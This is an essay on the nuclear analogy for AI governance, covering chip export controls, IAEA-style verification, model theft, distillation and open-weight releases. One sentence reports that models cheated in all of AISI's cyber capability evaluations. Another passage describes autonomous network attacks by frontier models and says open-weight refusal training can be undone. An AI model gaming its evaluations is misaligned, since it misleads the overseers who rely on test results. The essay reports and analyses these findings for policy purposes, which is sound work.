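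The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that AI is closer to industrialisation itself than to a nuclear bomb, which "does one thing". He was responding to a dispute over who should control the models. In early 2026 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The technology analyst Ben Thompson commented that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. Patel replied that, by this logic, governments during the Industrial Revolution would have had the right to requisition any factory and destroy any business that refused to comply. Industrialisation also made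 aerial bombing and chemical weapons possible, and Patel says free societies dealt with these by banning or regulating specific uses while leaving the rest of industry alone. He wants the same for AI, with laws against destructive acts such as cyberattacks that apply whether a person or a machine carries them out.

Patel's own list of industrialisation's weapons includes nuclear ones, which is awkward for him because governments took control of the materials and factories for those, rather than only regulating their use. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why governments could control electricity less tightly. Electricity also goes into making weapons, but a government can leave power generation completely open and keep secret only the last few steps that turn its products into arms. Governments directly oversee an unusually large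 part of the supply chain for nuclear weapons, even compared with other weapons.

The comparison with industry therefore holds only if the last few steps from general-purpose tool to weapon are hard. A country that buys lathes still has to design a gun, make it and train someone to fire it. If a frontier model needs only an instruction and a network connection to break into computer systems, there is no separate stage of weapons production to control.

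### The line between civil and military work

Nuclear controls rely on a separation between civilian and military uses. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point to two processes that a country doesn't need if it only wants electricity: enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries on this basis. The partner receives fuel for light-water reactors and agrees not to enrich uranium or use heavy-water reactors, which are better suited to making plutonium. If it starts enriching, everyone can see that it has broken the agreement. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI has no equivalent separation. A system that helps scientists design a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and a program that writes a company's mass emails could just as easily write disinformation.

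They draw the nuclear line too sharply when they claim that enrichment and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose. France reprocesses spent fuel commercially, and most power reactors need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. The same centrifuges can enrich it further, to the 90 per cent or so that bomb makers prefer, and most of the work lies in the early stages. Because enrichment has both uses, Iran could enrich uranium for years while insisting that its purposes were peaceful.

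Even so, nuclear inspectors can measure how much uranium a country has and how highly enriched it is, so governments can argue about where to set a limit and then check whether the country has kept to it. Nobody can do this with a model's weights, because an ability such as finding flaws in a bank's software is not stored in one part of the file, where an inspector could measure it or a developer could remove it.

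Developers can try to separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge earlier, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this was "effective and selective" for open-weight protein models, although users might undo it with further training. So at least some dangerous knowledge can be separated out in biology. This is much harder in computer security, because an engineer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and the quickest way to prove that the flaw matters is often to build the attack.

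### Inventing a technology and spreading it

If AI is a general-purpose technology, it may also change the balance of power differently from nuclear weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), argues that countries rise more by spreading such a technology through their whole economy than by inventing it or dominating the newest industries. The advantage arrives late, often decades after the invention, because it depends on many ordinary firms learning to use the technology. The countries that manage this have what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning the colleges, professional bodies and technical standards that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

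One of Ding's cases is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain. Ding attributes the American rise to machine tools and interchangeable parts. British engineers had pioneered many of the tools, but American firms spread the methods from firearms to sewing machines and bicycles, helped by a growing supply of mechanical engineers with practical training. If power came from leading the newest industries, Germany should have come out on top, because it had the most impressive new industry of the time, chemicals, and led the world in synthetic dyes. Ding interprets the 1980s in the same way. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan never overtook the United States.

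Ding and Allan Dafoe have extended the argument to armies, again using electricity as the example. They found that its military effects were broad and slow to arrive, and that they favoured countries with a strong industrial base in the technology. Dafoe (2022) likewise expects the changes from AI to be "broad, deep, and hard to foresee". If they are right, a government that keeps a rival away from the newest model for a year gains little when the rival's factories and hospitals make better use of last year's model. The proliferation frame assumes nearly the opposite, that what matters most about a country is whether it has the weapon.

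Ding's theory explains which economies lead over decades, but a country that invents a technology can do a lot of damage in the meantime. Germany's chemical industry did not make it the leading economy. But in the First World War it made explosives from nitrogen in the air after the British blockade had cut off nitrate from Chile, and it supplied the chlorine that German troops released at Ypres in 1915. Governments that worry about a frontier model's hacking ability fear a similar lead in one field, which can matter in a war long before the economic effects arrive. Ding also has few cases, since economic leadership rarely changes hands. In none of them could the technology do much to speed its own adoption, as a model might by writing the software that firms need to use it.

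### Weapon-like abilities in a general model

The best evidence of such an ability comes from AISI's tests of whether a model can take over a company's network. The institute built a simulated network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four sub-networks, and laid out a 32-step attack on it, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network and works alone, using each weakness it finds to reach the next machine.

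AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack in April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and in 3 of 10 according to figures AISI gave later. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10. That version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower involves industrial control systems, and no earlier model had completed it. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be luck, but the change from no model finishing before April to two finishing by May is harder to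 put down to chance.

These networks were easy targets. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. In July 2026 it also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so completing a task does not always show that a model has the skill AISI set out to test. But AISI also capped the computing power for each attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the cap, so an attacker with more money could expect better results.

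OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra included well-protected software. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed the model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules, the first time it had done so for any model. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

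Astra scored 100 per cent on an existing test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as a well-protected browser opened a file. It also worked out how an ordinary user of a well-protected operating system could take full control of the machine.

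OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical", ran these tests and sells the model. A company might welcome the publicity of having made something dangerous, but the finding also brought delays and limits on who can use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, provides some outside support. It reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That confirms a large jump, though Astra left 140 challenges unsolved.

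Two days after the designation, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described the same model as the most capable the company had ever broadly deployed. So a product for office workers and programmers is also the first that OpenAI thinks can attack many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Extra restrictions limit access to its most advanced hacking abilities, but those abilities are part of the same model. Electricity customers, by contrast, do not receive bomb-grade uranium along with their power, so no filter is needed to keep it from them.

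A hacking ability is still much weaker than a warhead. The harm it does depends on the target, and defenders can use it first, whereas nobody can use a warhead to make a city harder to destroy. OpenAI was reporting the two V8 flaws to the software's maintainers, and once they fix a flaw, attacks that use it stop working on every updated machine. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published in August, described these advances as helping defence as well as attack. How much they help defence depends on how quickly hospitals, utilities and small firms install the fixes, and many of them are slow.

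### Chakravorti's case for the nuclear comparison

Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) argued in *Foreign Policy* in March that people reflexively compare AI with electrification or the Industrial Revolution and should consider it alongside nuclear weapons. He sees similar systemic risks and need for coordination in both, and says the early years of each brought brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions.

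Some of these similarities are stronger than others. Brinkmanship fits the bomb far better than electricity, since rival governments never came close to war over electrification. Speculation fits general-purpose technologies at least as well, because investors lost fortunes on railways and electrical utilities. Inadequate institutions are normal for any new technology, and early factories were dangerous for decades before governments learned to inspect them. His best point is the need for coordination. Countries that electrified at different speeds did each other little harm, whereas a virus designed with a model's help in one country would spread to others.

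Very little of this depends on AI being a weapon. Chakravorti's case is mostly about governments, which may be as unprepared as they were in 1945 and as inclined to take risks with one another. The historian Niall Ferguson, who argued in June 2026 that AI had set off the most dangerous arms race in history between the United States and China, is also describing how rivals behave. Countries can race each other out of fear whatever they are building. Both men are drawing a warning from nuclear history, which is one of the uses Hatz found in the scholarly literature. Neither the warning nor the fear is a reason for a government to count the possessors of AI or to expect that denying access would work.

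### The model, its abilities and its uses

In an interview with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the journalist Derek Thompson suggested that the nuclear analogy applies only to the parts of the technology that resemble nuclear weapons. Making office workers a little more productive has no nuclear counterpart. This distinction is sensible, and whether AI is a weapon depends on whether "AI" means a model, one of its abilities or something a person does with it.

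Horowitz, Kahn and Patel are right that a frontier model as a whole is a general-purpose technology, and the adoption figures support them. This matters for the proliferation frame because an ally without frontier models would lose some growth and some of its own inventions. A promise of protection can make up for going without nuclear weapons, but it does not replace those losses. The stronger the evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology, the more a government would have to offer others to abstain.

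The claim that AI is not a weapon is true of most of its abilities, such as translating or summarising, but it is no longer a good description of the ability to break into well-protected systems on command. People who made that claim in 2024 and 2025 did so before any model had finished AISI's network attack, and long before OpenAI's designation of Astra. The ability is dual-use, and calling it only a weapon would ignore the engineers who need it for defence. But a government has reason to care who has it, however many people use the same model for ordinary work such as spreadsheets.

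Destructive uses of AI are easy to tell apart from ordinary ones. Breaking into a hospital's computers is an attack whichever tool the intruder chose, and Patel's proposal to ban destructive uses fits how the law already treats most tools. Such a ban works when the police can catch the offender and society can bear the harm in the meantime. The police can't catch many cyberattackers, because they are anonymous or live under a government that protects them, and society could not bear the harm from an engineered virus of the kind Amodei fears. For harms like these, a rule about use comes too late, and a government has to consider limiting the ability itself.

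The proliferation frame could therefore reasonably cover a short list of abilities that a government would want few actors to have, which is much narrower than "AI". But those abilities come in the same file as everything else the model can do, so the government would have to restrict the whole model or rely on safeguards that separate its uses. Restricting the whole model would also require controlling something developers cannot do without, and chips are the usual candidate.

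## Are advanced chips the equivalent of enriched uranium?

The physics of a simple atomic bomb has been public for decades, so nuclear controls focus on the two materials that can fuel one, highly enriched uranium and plutonium. These are *excludable inputs*, meaning that a bomb-maker needs one or the other and whoever holds them can keep them from others. If AI has an excludable input, it is probably the advanced chip.

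### From ore to bomb

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs, and only about 0.7 per cent is the uranium-235 that can. A country that wants a uranium bomb has to mine and purify the ore, turn the uranium into a gas, and spin the gas through long chains of centrifuges to separate the two forms. It then turns the enriched gas into metal and shapes the core. For a plutonium bomb, it irradiates uranium fuel in a reactor, which turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, and then extracts the plutonium chemically.

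The IAEA's full procedures begin after mining, once uranium is pure enough to make into reactor fuel or to enrich. From then on, the agency measures material in "significant quantities", the approximate amounts from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium below that level. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture.

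The agency also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into finished bomb parts. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal would take 7 to 10 days, spent fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors need to check more often on materials that take less time to convert.

Inspectors check a plant's books by comparing what came in, what went out and what remains. They count items, take samples for laboratory analysis, seal containers and install surveillance equipment. A government that wanted to cheat could falsify the records, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant during the inspection. In the early 1990s the agency discovered that some countries had activities they had never declared, so it sought wider powers to look for undeclared activities.

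IAEA safeguards still have large gaps. In 2024 the agency applied them in 190 states but could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The American environmental group NRDC has argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high, and *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats this criticism. So chips don't have to be perfectly controllable to match uranium.

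### The case for chips, and the case against

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use and sends the designs to a manufacturer, almost always the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. For the finest circuits, TSMC relies on machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Server makers then build the chips into racks, and data-centre operators link thousands of them together.

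Girish Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for controlling AI through chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They rate the inputs to AI by how easily an outsider can detect, measure and withhold them, and by how few suppliers there are. Compute scores high on all four. A chip can serve only so many users at once, and its owner can disconnect any of them. They put TSMC's share of the contract market for the most advanced chips at about 90 per cent in 2020, and Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre AI chips at over 90 per cent. Algorithms score low on detection and on withholding, because anyone can copy a published method. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict an encryption algorithm called RSA.

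*What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, likens training a model to enriching uranium because each is a long, difficult and expensive process that outsiders may be able to monitor. Parts of the chip supply chain are also more concentrated than the supply of nuclear dual-use products. Some steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while the dual-use products listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of governments that coordinates nuclear export rules, each have between 6 and 59.

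Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers, call chips the "closest analog" to enriched uranium but deny that AI has any excludable input. They point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expect Chinese firms to catch up in chipmaking because those firms have strong commercial reasons to do so. Better algorithms can also make up for missing hardware. They see the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere.

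Enriched uranium and plutonium are manufactured products, not scarce minerals as Horowitz and Kahn treat them. Uranium ore is fairly common, which is why the IAEA can be relaxed about mines. The ability to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel is scarce, though Pakistan and North Korea both acquired it despite export controls. Chips are similar, since silicon is abundant but the ability to print fine circuits on it is rare. The fact that others may eventually learn to make advanced chips doesn't show that chips are unsuitable for control, because the same reasoning would rule out uranium. Smuggling doesn't show it either, unless enough chips get through to matter.

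Improvements in algorithms are a much stronger objection to the comparison. A better design lets a bomb-maker use less uranium, but physics sets a minimum. Nobody knows of such a minimum for the computing that AI needs, and developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Enriched uranium goes into the bomb, but chips stay in the data centre after training a model and can train the next one. In this respect they are more like centrifuges. Nuclear suppliers restrict centrifuges, and inspectors can also weigh and sample the uranium that centrifuges produce. Chip controls have no such second layer, because a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Unlike centrifuges, chips are also available to rent over the internet, so a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia, train a model on them and download the result.

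Large AI data centres are easy to find. A site for training frontier models can cover several football fields and draw more than 100 megawatts, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 140 data centres of that size in 2023. They concede that a government might hide one underground, though nobody had yet shown that this could be done for AI. A bigger problem is that finding the building doesn't reveal who is using it or for what. An inspector who finds a trace of highly enriched uranium at a civilian plant knows that something is wrong, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks the same as one training a harmless model.

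Panda (2026) notes in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people who propose an IAEA for AI usually want it to monitor computing power as the IAEA monitors nuclear material, to check that civilian programmes really are civilian. Inspectors could confirm that a company's declared chips were still in their racks, but not that they were in peaceful use, because the same chips that recommend videos could also train a hacking model.

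Quantities of chips are also harder to interpret than quantities of nuclear material. Chips are easy to count, and training and running an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of them. A smuggler would need a fleet of lorries to move that many, but could carry 8 kilograms of plutonium in a bag. However, a significant quantity of nuclear material corresponds to the amount a bomb needs. A US rule of November 2026 sets a rough counterpart for chips by limiting the computing power that foreign data centres may provide to Chinese customers without a licence, but no particular capability begins at that limit. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

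Refusing to sell advanced chips is much more expensive than refusing to sell bomb-grade uranium, because ordinary customers want the same chips. A supplier can sell a power station all the fuel it needs and refuse to sell uranium enriched above 20 per cent, at almost no cost to the customer. Chips have no such dividing line. Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data-centre products in the three months to 25 October 2026, almost all of it from customers not suspected of any wrongdoing. A supplier government that restricts sales has to give up some of that income and persuade its own companies that the sacrifice is worthwhile.

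Advanced chips become outdated, whereas uranium enriched in 1965 is as useful to a bomb-maker as uranium enriched this year. A chip keeps working for years, but newer ones do the same job faster and with less electricity, so governments have to keep deciding which chips count as advanced. In December 2025 Washington agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200, which it had previously banned from sale there, but it kept its ban on the newer Blackwell chips. A country that has only older chips falls behind in developing the most capable models, but it can still use those chips to train or run models as capable as earlier ones.

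Advanced chips also have substitutes. A company can use a larger number of weaker chips, buy from Chinese manufacturers, write more efficient software or rent capacity abroad. All of these have drawbacks, and according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Chinese chips may not match Nvidia's performance or software in every use. But they give a buyer refused the best chips alternatives that a country refused both enriched uranium and plutonium doesn't have.

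### What the controls have done

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Klyman and Piliero accuse Nvidia of repeatedly circumventing the rules. In 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Neither rule clearly covered renting access to the chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

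In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the closest any government has come to writing a non-proliferation regime for AI. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers of access. It also put model weights under export control, treating them like enriched uranium. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and no one ever enforced it. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, along with the control on weights. So nobody can judge from experience whether such a regime would have worked.

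The United States then loosened its policy on sales to China. From January 2026 the bureau considered applications to sell the H200 and its AMD equivalent, the MI325X, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and sales to China could not exceed half of what the supplier sold to American customers. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the bureau approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports these figures from licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, were together approved for 272,000. The 879,000 chips are more than a thousand times the amount of hardware for which a data centre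 abroad now needs a licence from the bureau.

None of the approved H200s had arrived by May, and in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had started but were very few. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, for the H200 and related products, and announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. According to Financial Express, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. These figures are hard to reconcile, since 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would be $4,000 each, and an H200 costs many times that. Many of those chips must have been counted in other quarters' sales or not recorded as sales at all.

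Beijing was holding up the chips in Hong Kong because it had restricted imports to push Chinese companies towards domestic processors. A government that wanted a bomb would probably not hold up enriched uranium at its border. China's leaders seem to have put building up their own chip industry ahead of getting 600,000 Nvidia chips now, as Horowitz and Kahn would predict of a country facing export controls. Beijing's restrictions also make the effect of the American controls hard to measure, because some of China's shortage is self-imposed.

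Smuggling is harder still to measure. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, which he called implausible because the servers are so large and heavy. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged a group that included an Nvidia employee with using forklifts and shipping containers to smuggle such systems into China. The best-documented suspected case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that was once Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. Its Malaysian subsidiary imported $4.6 billion of hardware in the year to December 2025, according to trade data that the *Financial Times* obtained and NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* reported. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that much of it went on to China and sold for several times the normal price. When Indonesian police raided another subsidiary,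 they found rows of empty racks. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of banned customers in 2025, but Megaspeed received more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips over the next eight months, according to shipping records examined by *The New York Times* (republished in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*). About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on export compliance. Nobody has to report where a chip is a year after its sale, and no inspector checks. An IAEA inspector who found racks of fuel missing would start an investigation that day. The Megaspeed case looks like a failure to track chips, which governments could start doing, so it is a weaker objection to chip control than Horowitz and Kahn suppose.

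Renting chips may matter as much as smuggling them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers built their latest models on Blackwell chips, which they cannot legally import. The claim needs confirmation, but renting or smuggling would explain how they got the chips.

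Since 19 November 2026, the bureau has required suppliers anywhere in the world to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide more than the equivalent of 750 chips to Chinese customers. If the data centre won't say who its customers are, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows the limit will be exceeded. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. Online shops and social media companies that use the chips only to recommend products or posts are exempt from the data-centre limit, so the bureau has to trust what they report about how they use the chips.

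The limit applies to one data centre or to a linked group, so a customer could rent 700 chips at each of twenty unconnected sites. IAEA inspectors call the nuclear equivalent protracted diversion, in which a state removes a little material at a time until it has enough for a bomb. Splitting up the chips would make it much harder to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It would hardly hinder a company that only wanted to run finished models for customers.

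### What chip control can limit

Buyers on China's black market pay several times the normal price for advanced chips, which is good evidence that the controls make them hard to get. Training frontier models takes so many chips, in such visible buildings, that governments could plausibly keep the number of developers small for some years. Controls would work best on countries that have no chip industry. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China together controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power, so an agreement between the two could decide who else trains frontier models. Without China's agreement, American controls delay China and give it a reason to replace its foreign suppliers.

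Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls buy time, and ask how a government plans to use it. Nuclear controls also buy time, and a country that goes ten years without a bomb still has none at the end. Over ten years without frontier chips, however, a country will still get better software, cheaper chips and other people's published models.

Chip control also does very little to stop people who want to use a model rather than train one. A criminal with a stolen or downloaded copy would need far fewer than 750 chips, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find it extremely difficult to detect which computers were running it.

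## What happens once a model can be copied, stolen or matched?

Once a frontier model exists, others can get its abilities without repeating the original work. The developer may publish the weights, or a thief may copy them. A rival may train its own model on the first model's answers, or independently develop one just as good. Each route gives the recipient something different, and closing one leaves the others open, though people who worry about AI proliferation often treat them all as one leak.

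### Open release

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone its full capabilities at once. Users can build on the model without fearing that the developer will change or withdraw it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A release rarely includes the training data or the developer's experience, so modifying the model is much easier than building its successor. Users also need hardware, although many companies will run a popular open model for anyone who pays.

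A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of its control over misuse. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training. When AISI tested hacking ability, DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but not consistently, and the refusals barely affected the results. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not block the development or use of attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

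An open-weight release gives the public the finished model. No government has ever done anything like this with a nuclear weapon. The American government published a general account of the bomb project, the Smyth Report, in August 1945, but the report described the physics and the factories and provided no plutonium.

Whether to release a model openly is also a company's decision, and companies change their minds. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, recounts that Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open models in July 2024 and that Meta later moved towards keeping its newest models closed. Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek published R1. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October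 the model's weights were public, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked it as the best open-weight model at hacking. The supply of open models near the frontier therefore depends on the commercial plans of a few firms, and it could shrink without any treaty.

### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights is the closest AI equivalent to acquiring a finished bomb. The thief skips the research, data collection and months of training, much as a group that bought a warhead would skip enriching the uranium. The thief also doesn't need to understand how the model was made. The copy may lack some of the safeguards, since the filters that companies use to block dangerous answers are often separate programs that run alongside the model.

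A careful count will reveal that a country has lost a warhead, but a company still has its model after someone copies it and may never find out. IAEA-style bookkeeping therefore can't detect this kind of theft.

Copying a model also costs almost nothing, so a thief can give the file to ten allies and still have it. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but it still had to manufacture and ship the machines. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later Libya gave up its programme. Seizing a hard drive with a stolen model on it would have a comparable effect only if there were no other copies.

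A thief needs chips to run the model and engineers who can set it up. An attacker who wants to run one copy can rent or buy enough hardware, while a government that wants to serve a whole country needs data centres. Running a stolen model at either scale is easier than building a nuclear bomb. For the lone attacker, it is probably also easier than using a stolen bomb, because many warheads have coded locks and all of them need a way to reach their target.

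A stolen model, unlike a stolen warhead, also becomes less useful to a rival as newer models appear. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was the most capable model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one number. GPT-5 scores 150.0, and Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download from April 2026, scores 151.6, a difference well within the margin of error. A thief who stole GPT-5 on its release day would therefore have been about eight months ahead of someone who waited for Kimi K2.6.

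Eight months could matter in a war, and a capable thief could train the stolen model further. The model doesn't lose its abilities over time, so theft gives a terrorist a lasting advantage, while a rival state's advantage is temporary.

### Learning from another model's answers

To distil a strong model, a developer sends it many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. This takes far less computing than learning the same things from raw text, because the stronger model has already done much of the sorting of good answers from bad. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the larger original's ability with about 3 per cent of the computing.

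Distilling a model, which means training another model on its outputs, doesn't take much data. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

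Distillation doesn't transfer all of the original model's ability. R1 scored 97.3 per cent on a test of competition mathematics and 71.5 per cent on graduate-level science questions. A slightly smaller model distilled from it scored 94.3 and 62.1 per cent. A very small one scored 83.9 per cent in mathematics but only 33.8 per cent in science, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions. Distilled models may also do better on tests than in ordinary use. Training on other models' answers also can't fully replace the trial and error that a model usually needs to reason well across many kinds of task.

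Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, guesses from patchy evidence that distillation reduces the computing needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. A company can also limit distillation by withholding its strongest models from the public, but it loses customers by doing so. Countries could similarly learn about a rival's nuclear weapons from fallout. American scientists worked out from the debris of the first Soviet test, in 1949, that the bomb had used plutonium, but the debris couldn't supply the plutonium for another one.

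### Catching up independently

A rival that builds its own model gains more than a thief does, because it ends up with staff who can build the next one. Published papers, employees who change jobs and the knowledge that something is possible all make this easier. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Four months later DeepSeek's R1 became the first really capable open model of that kind, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information about it.

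Independent developers most often lack computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Even a company that learned every secret of a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leaders would advance in the meantime. The leaders can copy ideas too, especially from rivals that publish their models. Ho concludes that a tenfold disadvantage in computing power is probably too large for clever methods to overcome. Zhipu's Tang Jie has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

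Zhipu's models have stayed surprisingly close to the leading models. The simplest explanation, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), is that the company is very good at what it does and has worked on this family of models since 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The House Committee on Homeland Security instead attributes much of China's progress to copying. Both could be right, since a developer can distil one skill and develop another itself, and outsiders can rarely tell which it did. The difference matters for policy because a company can close the accounts of customers who distil its models, but no one can remove the expertise a rival has built through its own work.

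### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains that the cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising because each generation needs more chips, while the cost of reaching a level that someone else has already reached falls quickly. This undermines controls meant to keep others from matching existing models, but not controls meant to keep them from training the best ones.

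A government can set a frontier target or a fixed-capability target. A *frontier target* concerns only the most capable systems of the day. For example, a government might want to know who is about to build the most powerful model yet, and it would have to watch only a small number of enormous projects. A *fixed-capability target* concerns access to a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox or attack the American power grid. At first only a few companies can reach that level, so they are easy to watch. But more people can reach it every year, and a government that wants to keep the ability rare has to watch all of them.

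Toner asks the reader to imagine that nuclear technology had developed the way AI has, with the amount of uranium and the level of enrichment needed for a small bomb falling steadily. Controls would work well at first, because inspectors could track large uranium stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually anyone with a big enough plot of land would come under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Real bombs never became that easy to make. But Toner writes that an AI ability that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. In August 2025, Epoch AI put the delay at a year or less for models that fit on consumer graphics chips.

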